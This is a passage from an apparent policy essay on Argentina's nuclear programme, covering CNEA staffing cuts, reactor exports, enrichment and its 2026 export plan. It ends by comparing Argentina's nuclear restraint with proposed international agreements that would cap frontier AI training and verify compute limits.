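By CEPA's count, CNEA's staff fell by about 10 per cent, from 3,941 in November 2023 to 3,531 in June 2026. Other counts have slightly different starting totals but show similar losses. Most of those who left resigned, and the section heads' letter lists low pay as one of the main reasons. The wage bill fell about four times as fast as the number of staff, so average pay must have lost more than a third of its value. Diario Huarpe's *Crisis en la CNEA* reports that staff would need a 65 per cent rise to regain their 2023 pay, which implies a similar loss. In January 2026 a chemist with a postgraduate degree and 21 years' experience took home 1.5 million pesos, or roughly US$1,000.

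Many of these people still work in the nuclear industry in Argentina. Carolina Komar, a CNEA researcher and union delegate, told C5N that colleagues were joining Meitner and the Canadian company Candu Energy, which had opened offices in Buenos Aires and paid four times as much. Adriana Serquis, who led CNEA under the previous government and is now an opposition deputy, told Letra P that Meitner was hiring the middle managers who had worked on CAREM. A reactor company that hires Argentine engineers will keep some of their skills in use, but it has no obligation to train students, maintain laboratories or preserve knowledge it can't sell.

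The government thinks CNEA was too big. Federico Ramos Napoli heads the Secretariat for Nuclear Affairs, which Milei created within the economy ministry in December 2025 to supervise CNEA, which once answered directly to the president. He says that half the people in the nuclear sector are administrators, that politicians gave their supporters jobs at CNEA for decades, and that its staff doubled without any new source of income, according to LM Neuquén's *Argentina*. The professional staff's association replied that no research body pays for itself directly and immediately, and that earlier liberal governments had taken away CNEA's most profitable business, the power stations.

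The dispute intensified at the end of June 2026, when CNEA declined to renew 61 contracts and gendarmes entered its headquarters during the protests. Officials insisted that they had dismissed no nuclear engineers or specialised technicians (Reinhold 2026, *Los motivos detrás del conflicto en la CNEA*). The unions said that the cuts had reached CAREM and the chemical laboratories and left complex equipment without operators. Both accounts could be accurate if the 61 were mainly administrators and support staff on whom the laboratories relied. The resignations matter more than the dismissals, because CNEA has lost several times as many people to them.

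### Pride in the exports and in Grossi

Argentines who disagree on almost everything else about nuclear policy agree that the reactor exports are a national achievement. The unions that accuse Milei's government of wrecking CNEA list research-reactor exports among CNEA's successes. Mondino told the IAEA's members in 2024 that Argentina was a responsible and reliable exporter of nuclear technology to every continent, according to Infobae's *Diana Mondino se reunió en Viena con el director de la OIEA* (2024). She also defended "technological sovereignty", a phrase her government's opponents often use, and called ABACC a world example of cooperation and trust, according to Radio JAI's *Argentina hace un llamado a que cesen la retórica nuclear* (2024). CARI's *Consideraciones sobre el Programa Nuclear Argentino* (2021), written by nuclear specialists at the foreign-policy council under the previous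 government, describes the sector as important to Argentina's position in the international order.

Newspapers use the same language. When the government announced the ACR-300, which it hopes to export, La Nación's *Milei descubrió un poder que la Argentina no sabía que tenía* described a chance to play in an exclusive international league of high technology. The reactor did not yet exist, and the reporter's enthusiasm may have come as much from American investment as from engineering.

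Grossi's office has become part of this national pride. He stood beside Milei in December 2024 when the president launched a nuclear plan that included the ACR-300, uranium exports and a "nuclear city" in Patagonia for data centres. At the 2026 NPT review conference, Argentina's diplomats cited the country's record as a responsible exporter and praised Grossi's leadership of the IAEA (Delegación Argentina, *Comité Principal III*). By then he was also their candidate for UN Secretary-General, so they had a practical reason to praise him.

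Serquis and the unions take pride in the country's nuclear reputation, but they cite it as a reason to spend more on the programme. After the June dismissals, Serquis argued that Argentina could not increase its exports while it drove out the professionals it had trained. Among the people who care most about the programme, foreign recognition seems to have raised expectations rather than satisfied them.

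The government is dissatisfied for a different reason. In its nuclear policy guidelines, published on 31 May 2026, the anniversary of CNEA's foundation, it complains that Argentina has produced world-class nuclear science for decades without turning it into an industry of matching size. Ramos Napoli was blunter at the launch, where he accused the sector of replacing accountability with "the invocation of its own strategic importance", as Ámbito's *Día de la Energía Atómica* reported. He was criticising the programme for relying on its prestige, so he was far from content with its standing.

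### Enrichment at Pilcaniyeu after 1995

CNEA's decision to reopen the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant in 2010 is the strongest sign that Argentina might still want a weapons option. In 2015 Fernández de Kirchner announced that the country was enriching uranium again, though only in small quantities. In 2016 a new laser method was still at the proof-of-concept stage. CNEA was therefore a long way from the large-scale enrichment the government had described to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2014.

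Enrichment had civilian uses too. CAREM was designed to run on uranium enriched to 3.4 per cent, and the research reactors need enriched fuel. Argentina has long opposed proposals to put enrichment under international control, arguing that they would widen the gap between countries with the technology and those without it. Merke presents this as a matter of equal rights. The enrichment plant has operated under inspection by both ABACC and the IAEA, and inspectors would probably notice an attempt to divert its uranium, but the plant gives Argentine engineers practice that they could use if a future government left the treaties.

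CNEA has kept at least some of this expertise. The 94 people who signed the April 2026 letter included the head of an isotope separation division and the manager responsible for nuclear applications of lasers. Their titles do not prove that either unit is enriching uranium, since engineers also separate isotopes to make heavy water. Both complained in the letter that whole working groups had disappeared and that valuable equipment stood idle for lack of maintenance. A government that wanted to keep a weapons option open would have good reason to protect its isotope separation and laser units first.

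The present government talks about the fuel cycle mainly as a business. *¿Qué se hace con el uranio argentino?* (Abel, 2026) reports that CNEA is transferring its method of making uranium hexafluoride to Dioxitek, a state company that will try to produce it on an industrial scale. Enrichment plants turn this compound into gas and process it. Few companies sell it, and Western buyers want alternatives to Russian suppliers, so the commercial argument is plausible. Argentina could also use the compound in its own enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.

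A trade agreement with the United States could eventually make enriching uranium at home more attractive. The two governments signed it in February 2026, and in early December Milei was still trying to get Congress to approve it. *Milei busca aprobar en extraordinarias el acuerdo ARTI con Estados Unidos*, published by El Destape, which is strongly hostile to the government, reports that the agreement would forbid Argentina to buy reactors, fuel rods and enriched uranium from certain countries. If its account is correct, Argentina would have fewer foreign suppliers of enriched fuel, much as it did in the late 1970s, when American restrictions helped persuade CNEA to build Pilcaniyeu. But this time Argentina would have accepted the restriction voluntarily, and American companies would presumably be willing to sell.

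### Nuclear submarines and wider inspections

Talk of nuclear-powered vessels is a milder sign of unmet ambition. When the defence minister, Nilda Garré, announced work on naval propulsion in 2010, the budget was growing, Pilcaniyeu was reopening and Brazil was pursuing its own nuclear submarine. A submarine would have given the navy prestige and matched Brazil without breaking any treaty. It would also have given Argentina a military reason to enrich uranium. Argentina still has no nuclear-powered submarine or icebreaker, and it is unlikely to fit a reactor into a submarine soon because it has been unable to finish a 25-megawatt one on land. None of the four aims in the 2026 guidelines is military.

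Argentina's reluctance to sign the Additional Protocol, which would give IAEA inspectors wider access, has lasted much longer. Merke explained in 2016 that Argentine officials objected to extra duties for countries without nuclear weapons while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals. They also thought the protocol came close to restricting development. Critics can reply that a country with nothing to hide loses little by signing, and that the protocol exists to find undeclared sites like the one Argentina had at Pilcaniyeu before 1983. Argentina has answered that two sets of inspectors already check it, which was enough for the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2011.

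Brazil probably explains more of this reluctance than any wish for a weapon. Merke thought that Brazil was unlikely to sign and that Argentina would make a serious mistake by signing alone, because mutual inspection depends on the two countries having the same obligations. In 2014 and the first half of 2015, Argentina alone funded ABACC, the agency that runs the inspections, because Brazil was in recession and had not paid its share. If Argentina had resented inspection, it could have let the agency run short of money and blamed Brazil.

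The United States has often encouraged its partners to adopt the Additional Protocol, and it may now have an opportunity to raise the matter with Argentina. In February 2026 officials from both countries said they wanted to speed up negotiations on a new nuclear cooperation agreement to replace one that expires in 2027, and their agenda included export controls and safeguards verification, according to Infobae's *Argentina y Estados Unidos ratificaron su cooperación bilateral* (2026). If Milei's government accepted the protocol without Brazil, that would suggest that good relations with Washington had become more important to Argentina than equal treatment.

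### The export plan of 2026

The government's current strategy ranks nuclear standing below income. Its guidelines list four aims in order of priority: high-value exports, a secure electricity supply, the preservation of national technical skills, and regional leadership with a stronger position abroad. When two aims conflict, officials must follow the higher one, as La Nación's *El Gobierno redefinió la política nuclear* explains. Any new power station must compete on cost with other sources of electricity, and officials may not justify it by the sector's prestige, according to Infobae's *Tras los cambios y la crisis en el sector, presentaron el Plan* (2026).

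Argentine officials clearly think that the country's record of restraint helps sell its nuclear technology. Infobae's *El Gobierno presentó su política nuclear* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, the government means to offer Argentina's peaceful history and compliance with non-proliferation rules as proof that it is a credible partner. But the guidelines came more than thirty years after the first commitments, so they show how a later government uses that history, not why Menem's government accepted the treaties.

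Ramos Napoli presented the plan to the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna in September 2026. He said the challenge was to turn seven decades of nuclear skills into projects, partnerships and concrete results, according to Ámbito's *Argentina presentó en Viena su estrategia para expandir el sector nuclear*. The heads of CNEA, INVAP, Nucleoeléctrica and several other companies joined him to discuss new markets and investment with Grossi. An IAEA chief can discuss such plans with any member, so the meeting was not improper, but few exporters of Argentina's size can bring their industry's leaders to meet a compatriot in that post.

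So far the plan has produced more agreements than sales:

| Partner or project | What the parties have agreed or proposed | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Romania's nuclear operator | Technical help with extending the life of its reactors (July 2026), then a memorandum on wider cooperation (September 2026) | Under the memorandum, the two companies will only explore opportunities |
| Candu Energy, Canada | A framework agreement for engineering and assistance in Canada and elsewhere (November 2026) | The two companies have yet to negotiate specific contracts |
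| RA-10 | A private partner would run the reactor commercially and invest US$200 million in an isotope plant | The choice of partner |
| Nucleoeléctrica | The government plans to sell 44 per cent of the company | The buyer |

The Canadian and Romanian agreements cover services for power stations, which is new business for an industry known abroad for research reactors. Nucleoeléctrica can offer them because it recently overhauled Embalse, a Canadian-designed station, to run for another 30 years. Perfil's *Argentina exportará servicios para centrales nucleares de Rumania* (2026) and Ámbito's *Nucleoeléctrica Argentina firmó un acuerdo con Candu Energy para exportar servicios nucleares* both describe attempts to sell that experience. Restraint probably helped here. Canada held back nuclear contracts in the 1970s because Argentina refused full-scope safeguards, and it would hardly have let its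 reactor company hire Argentine engineers then. Awkwardly, Candu Energy is also one of the companies recruiting CNEA's staff.

Under the RA-10 proposal, the state would keep ownership and a veto over important decisions, while the private partner would pay the running costs and sell isotopes abroad. The government argues that it cannot afford to develop the business itself. CEPA objects to the sale of Nucleoeléctrica because the company made a profit in 2023 and 2025. It also objects more broadly that Argentina is abandoning a fuel cycle based on natural uranium and heavy water, which it mastered at great expense, for one that suits the United States. Nicolás Malinovsky, an engineer at Nucleoeléctrica, told Río Negro that the government wanted to keep only the niches that could work with the American nuclear industry.

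American money seems to have shaped the plan. In September 2025, when the peso was collapsing, the US Treasury promised Argentina a credit line of US$20 billion. La Nación reports that talks about the ACR-300 sped up during the negotiations over the credit line. Guido di Tella gave much the same reason for Menem's nuclear policy when he described the United States as Argentina's main creditor and investor. In both periods, a government that needed American support reshaped the nuclear programme to suit Washington, which fits Solingen's account of liberalising coalitions better than any theory based on national pride.

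### Why no government has sought a bomb

Since 1995 no Argentine government has proposed leaving the NPT or ending inspections, and the fiercest critics of the budget cuts ask for wages, laboratories and power stations. Budgets and opinion surveys cannot show why. A country satisfied with its standing would leave the weapons option closed, but so would one that felt no threat, could not afford a bomb, feared sanctions or had never wanted a weapon. Merke emphasises the lack of threats, since South America is mostly free of conflict between states. Hymans would say that Argentina's leaders did not want a bomb even when they were more worried about their neighbours.

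Carasales's 1996 poll suggests that the link between public opinion and policy can be weak. More respondents would have kept or used the weapons option than agreed with giving it up, yet politicians left the treaties alone. The poll took place before INVAP won the Australian contract and long before Grossi's election, so it cannot show whether those successes changed anyone's mind. Even if a new poll found overwhelming opposition to nuclear weapons, it would not show why, because people may reject a bomb on moral grounds, because of the cost, or because they have never thought much about it. It would also reveal little about the views of the few officials who would make the decision.

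The timing of the budget changes is slightly more informative. If civilian success kept Argentina from wanting a bomb, interest in weapons should have grown when the civilian programme was doing badly. But CNEA closed its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in the lean 1990s and reopened it in 2010, when the agency's budget had risen by more than three-quarters in three years. The deep cuts since 2023 have led to strikes and resignations but no campaign for weapons. Argentina seems to pursue sensitive technology only when it has money to spend, whatever its standing abroad.

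This is still an imperfect test of status theory, which concerns the loss of foreign esteem rather than public money. Argentina kept selling reactors and held the IAEA post throughout the recent cuts. Grossi's poor results in New York are closer to a loss of esteem, but they are only weeks old, and governments that rejected him as Secretary-General may still respect Argentina's nuclear record.

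## Whether the case carries over to states asked to forgo frontier AI

No treaty yet asks a country to give up frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. But in 2025 and 2026 researchers drafted agreements that would, and some of these drafts borrowed from the NPT. A government asked to do so might look at Argentina and hope to stop short of the frontier, excel at something else and win respect for it.

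Many of these governments would be AI middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term for advanced economies other than the United States and China, the two countries where companies develop frontier models. It adds that international relations scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some writers doubt that these countries should pass AI laws at all, and one critic, Leicht, questions the theory of change behind much of the advice they receive.

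### What the proposals ask for and offer

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Members would also stop research that leads towards superintelligence and house any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities.

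These limits are strict. By the paper's estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

In return, members could keep using existing AI and developing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. To attract reluctant governments, Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while holding economic sanctions in reserve. They modelled their preamble on the NPT's and quote its principle that all members should share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

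Their draft limits training by every member, including the United States and China, whereas the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons. That difference would have mattered to Argentine diplomats.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a cap on computation might end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, and that they raise the cap in steps as the danger recedes. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development. He also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, as the NPT allows. He thinks NPT members accepted costly inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Argentina fits this explanation poorly, since fear of nuclear war is not among the nine reasons Carasales gives for its change of policy.

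Other proposals rely more on trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews benefit-sharing, in which leading countries distribute AI resources and technology to encourage others to sign. The leaders might also gain by reaching more customers. The review also describes a proposed International AI Organization that would certify countries whose rules met common standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Under this plan, a middle power could keep its AI industry but would have to regulate it to the common standard.

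*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats, as Cold War nuclear strategy did, rather than on a treaty like the NPT. It argues that rival states can already deter one another from destabilising AI projects because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. It also proposes keeping weaponisable AI away from rogue actors and encourages states to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. A middle power that held back under this system would mainly gain safety from sabotage.

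The rewards for states that forgo frontier AI are much vaguer than the restrictions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours agreements against proliferation, lists how to share the benefits globally as an open research question. Argentina's negotiators were in a similar position in 1990, since nobody had offered them reactor contracts or the leadership of the IAEA.

### Specialisations that would remain

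The proposals mention several kinds of work that a country could do without building frontier systems, but they mostly treat this work as tasks an agreement would create, not as rewards for particular countries. Scher and colleagues propose an inspectorate with divisions for tracking chips, checking how owners use them and controlling research, and some country would have to host it. Finke expects AI safety work to continue under a cap, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists proposals for joint international laboratories. Narrow medical and scientific models would presumably count as safe applications.

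Another candidate is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and whether it is dangerous. The British government's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models that American companies build. But Britain did not give up frontier AI to get this role, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Taiwan is the best example of a place that has become indispensable without leading in AI models. It makes most of the world's AI chips, while American companies built every model that has set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities since 2023. Although Taiwan does not belong to the NPT, it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues think a similar arrangement could bring Taiwan into an AI agreement.

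Taiwan's chip industry grew out of decades of investment, not a bargain over AI, so its success is not evidence that states benefit from restraint. A strict cap on training would probably also reduce demand for its most advanced chips. Chipmaking, the most profitable specialisation, therefore depends on other countries continuing to race to develop frontier AI, whereas an AI inspectorate would have much less to do unless they stopped.

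### Argentina's plans for nuclear-powered data centres

Argentina's government hoped to make money from frontier AI without building any. Its nuclear plan of December 2024 included a "nuclear city" in Patagonia, where reactors would power the data centres of foreign technology companies. Demian Reidel, a physicist who led President Milei's council of advisers at the time, designed the plan. TRT Español's *El plan de Milei para posicionar a Argentina como líder* said the official presentation lacked concrete details.

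Reidel has since left the government, and the newspaper Río Negro reports that the plan appears to have collapsed entirely. Part of it survives in the ACR-300, a small reactor the government announced in July 2026. 2duerighe's *Argentina, il governo Milei investe sul nucleare* still links it to the aim of hosting large data centres. But the reactor would stand at Atucha, in Buenos Aires province, far from Patagonia. U-238's *Argentina impulsa una nueva central nuclear privada* (2026) describes it as a proposal that would take five years to carry out once the regulator approved it, so it could hardly produce electricity before the middle of 2031.

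According to TRT Español, which cites the news site La Política Online, Milei had also promised Washington that he would cancel Atucha III. The Chinese-backed power station would have generated four times as much electricity as the ACR-300.

A smaller project makes better use of what Argentine nuclear companies can already do. Río Negro's *La carrera por abastecer a la IA abre una oportunidad* reports a letter of intent between Terra Innovatum, a European reactor company, and Waiken ILW, a media and technology group. They will study whether eight 1-megawatt reactors could power data centres for DirecTV in Argentina and Sky in Brazil. Conuar, a fuel manufacturer that CNEA partly owns, might make zirconium alloy and stainless steel components, and Argentina might get an assembly plant for the region. But nobody has ordered a reactor yet, and all eight would together produce less than 1 per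 cent of the power that the largest AI data centres need.

Foreign companies are still interested in Patagonia, which Miller (2026), in *La industria tecnológica mundial explora la Patagonia*, attributes to its cold climate, available energy and large amounts of land. But these companies may not want nuclear power. Vernieri (2026), in *Centros de Datos en la Patagonia I*, a reader's letter to the newspaper El Chubut, claims that investors have been rejecting it. A letter is weak evidence, but construction times also give investors a reason to avoid nuclear power. Finke notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, and few investors would wait five years for a reactor when the data centre could be ready that soon. Argentina could therefore become a host for AI with little involvement from its nuclear engineers.

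### Reactors and AI models compared

Nuclear negotiators can base a fairly stable limit on physics, because better engineering does little to change the material a bomb needs. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, but inspectors can measure how far the enrichment has gone.

AI negotiators would have to set limits on a technology that keeps changing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers could then train it without asking anyone. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, whereas the 1991 safeguards agreement left Argentina free to study enrichment as long as inspectors could check the material. A general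 model's uses are also hard to separate, since the same system can help a doctor read test results and a criminal write malicious software.

Inspection looks more practical. AI chips are expensive, few companies make them, and developers need thousands to train a frontier model. The chip speeds in the draft treaty imply that the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, running at half its theoretical speed, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about two weeks to perform 10²². Inspectors could therefore focus on large data centres, at least until better training methods made small ones dangerous.

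Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of a physical material, so missing uranium shows up in their records, but a trained model is a computer file that someone can copy without removing anything. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and running whistleblower programmes. They admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Argentina resisted full inspection because it had a similar fear of industrial espionage.

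An AI agreement could draw on Argentina's experience by copying the 1991 rule that lets a government keep sensitive designs on its own premises. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China each to verify compliance themselves, alongside a common inspectorate, much as Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other alongside the IAEA since the 1990s.

The market for specialists is less encouraging. Large manufacturers of power stations had little advantage over INVAP in designing one-off research reactors, but large AI companies can enter specialist fields cheaply by adapting products they already have. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, describes a version of the company's newest frontier model configured for lawyers. In OpenAI's own results, this version scored higher than the general model on a test of legal assignments, and the general model itself passed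 more than twice as often as a rival model, Claude Fable 5.2.

These companies would find it harder to take over specialisations that depend on trust. A country with no frontier developer has no national company to protect, so other governments might accept its evaluators or inspectors more readily than American or Chinese ones.

The recognition that status theorists consider essential would come from very few governments. Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China would appoint the inspectorate's Director-General and could recall that person at any time. Either government could block an appointment. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the council on "the NPT's Board of Governors", by which they must mean the IAEA's, but no country has a veto on that board. A candidate from a middle power would therefore face a contest more like Grossi's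 for UN Secretary-General, in which any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, than the one he won to lead the IAEA.

Argentina also had nuclear expertise before it accepted any limits, as its early reactor sales showed. Few middle powers are as close to the frontier in AI. Mistral, the leading French developer, released a model in April 2026 that scored 142.5 on Epoch AI's index. An OpenAI model released five days earlier scored 161.7. The best American model had reached Mistral's level in December 2024, which puts France about 16 months behind even though no treaty restricts its AI development.

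A country in that position would give up little by promising not to build frontier systems, and for the same reason other governments would have little reason to reward it. The United States valued Argentina's restraint because American officials thought an Argentine bomb was possible.

### Falling behind under two rules

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each AI model. Globaia, a website that charts the scores, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch set GPT-5's score at 150 and that of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, so a score is useful only for comparing models. Epoch also recalculates the scores as it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

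GPT-5 set the record of 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 167 in September 2026. If an agreement in August 2025 had stopped one country from building anything better than GPT-5 while developers elsewhere carried on, that country would have been 17 points behind thirteen months later. If the agreement had instead let the country follow the frontier with a four-month delay, the gap would have been about 5 points, based on the pace of about 15 points a year that Epoch AI measured after April 2024.

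| Rule from August 2025 | Best system permitted in September 2026 | Points behind in September 2026 | Points behind after three years at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing better than GPT-5 | 150 | 17 | 45 |
| Follow the frontier four months behind | About 162 | About 5 | About 5 |

Under a freeze, the gap equals the pace of progress multiplied by the time since the freeze began, so it keeps growing. With a delay, the time is fixed at the length of the delay, so the gap grows only if progress speeds up. If the pace doubled to 30 points a year, the country with the four-month delay would be 10 points behind. The actual scores roughly match the estimated gap of 5 points. Four months before GPT-6 Astra, the best model on Epoch AI's list was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7.

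A 5-point gap is within the uncertainty of a single score, since Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 6 points wide, but a 17-point gap is not. The September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 17 points less than GPT-5, so a frozen company 17 points behind would be like one trying to sell that Gemini model in August 2025 to customers who could buy GPT-5.

A freeze would quickly ruin any specialisation that depends on general ability, such as legal drafting, programming or medical advice. A company might keep some customers through exclusive data, knowledge of a local language or a regulator's approval, but each new frontier model would make those advantages less valuable. The company would also face pressure on price. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November. OpenAI says it beat GPT-6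 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Epoch's index does not measure cost, so it understates how far a frozen company would fall behind commercially.

A four-month delay would do much less damage. A hospital that needs a year to approve new software would hardly notice it, and a specialist with good data could still offer the better product.

But a country allowed to follow the leaders so closely would give up very little. It would need nearly the same chips, engineers and data centres as they do, and could catch up soon after deciding to. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because a rival might build a frontier data centre in about that time. The nuclear equivalent would be a country that kept the option to build weapons. A shorter delay would therefore better protect a country's specialisation but reassure other governments less.

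Evaluators, chip makers and data-centre hosts would suffer less under a freeze because they need frontier systems to exist somewhere but don't have to build them. An evaluator in the frozen country could keep testing American models if the companies gave it access. But the companies could also refuse, as American officials did when they blocked the enriched uranium that Argentina needed for its reactor in Peru. A freeze on training would also be easy to get around. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 157 in July 2026, so a company in the frozen country could use a better model than it could legally build.

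Both rules assume that other countries keep advancing. If everyone accepted the same cap, as Scher and colleagues propose, no country would fall behind merely by signing. Specialists could then invest with some confidence that a much better general model would not replace their products the following year. But this protection would be incomplete, because better methods could still improve models below the cap.

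### The best arguments for and against the analogy

Supporters of the analogy can point out that the clearest practical benefit Argentina gained from its commitments was permission to trade. The draft AI treaty would similarly allow only members to own or operate the chips that, without supervision, might lead to superintelligence. For a country that imports all its advanced chips, access to them could be worth far more than any ceremonial honour. Its government could sign for that reason alone, as Menem's government signed without any promise of reactor sales.

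The analogy is also politically useful, because a leader who agrees to inspection can present it as the start of a national industry. Argentina's experience makes this believable, since the country kept its engineers, its research and even its right to enrich uranium.

The main argument against the analogy is that a state forgoing frontier AI would lose more economically than Argentina did. Argentina gave up the freedom to build a bomb, which it could not have sold and probably did not want. It kept reactors, isotopes and nearly everything else that had civilian customers, although its export rules later barred most sales of sensitive plants. Frontier AI is a commercial product used in many industries. A government that gave it up would lose sales, tax revenue and perhaps a good deal of economic growth, as well as whatever military advantage the technology brings.

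A state that forgoes frontier AI and specialises instead might also lose its customers, because a better general AI model may do the specialist's work. By contrast, Argentina's customers still needed research reactors as a source of neutrons, however far the nuclear powers' weapons advanced. Finke considers it uncertain whether countries with advanced AI would keep gaining from trade with countries that lack it. If they did not, evaluators and inspectors might keep their jobs, but most other specialists would struggle to find foreign buyers.

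The objection is stronger than the analogy when only some countries hold back, since their specialists would have to compete with systems that improve every few months. It is weaker against a cap that binds everyone. Then a middle power would lose little ground to the leaders, and access to chips could be a good reason to sign. Even so, a successful specialisation might not satisfy the government for long. INVAP had a large reactor running in Australia by 2006, yet CNEA reopened its enrichment plant four years later, when it had the money.
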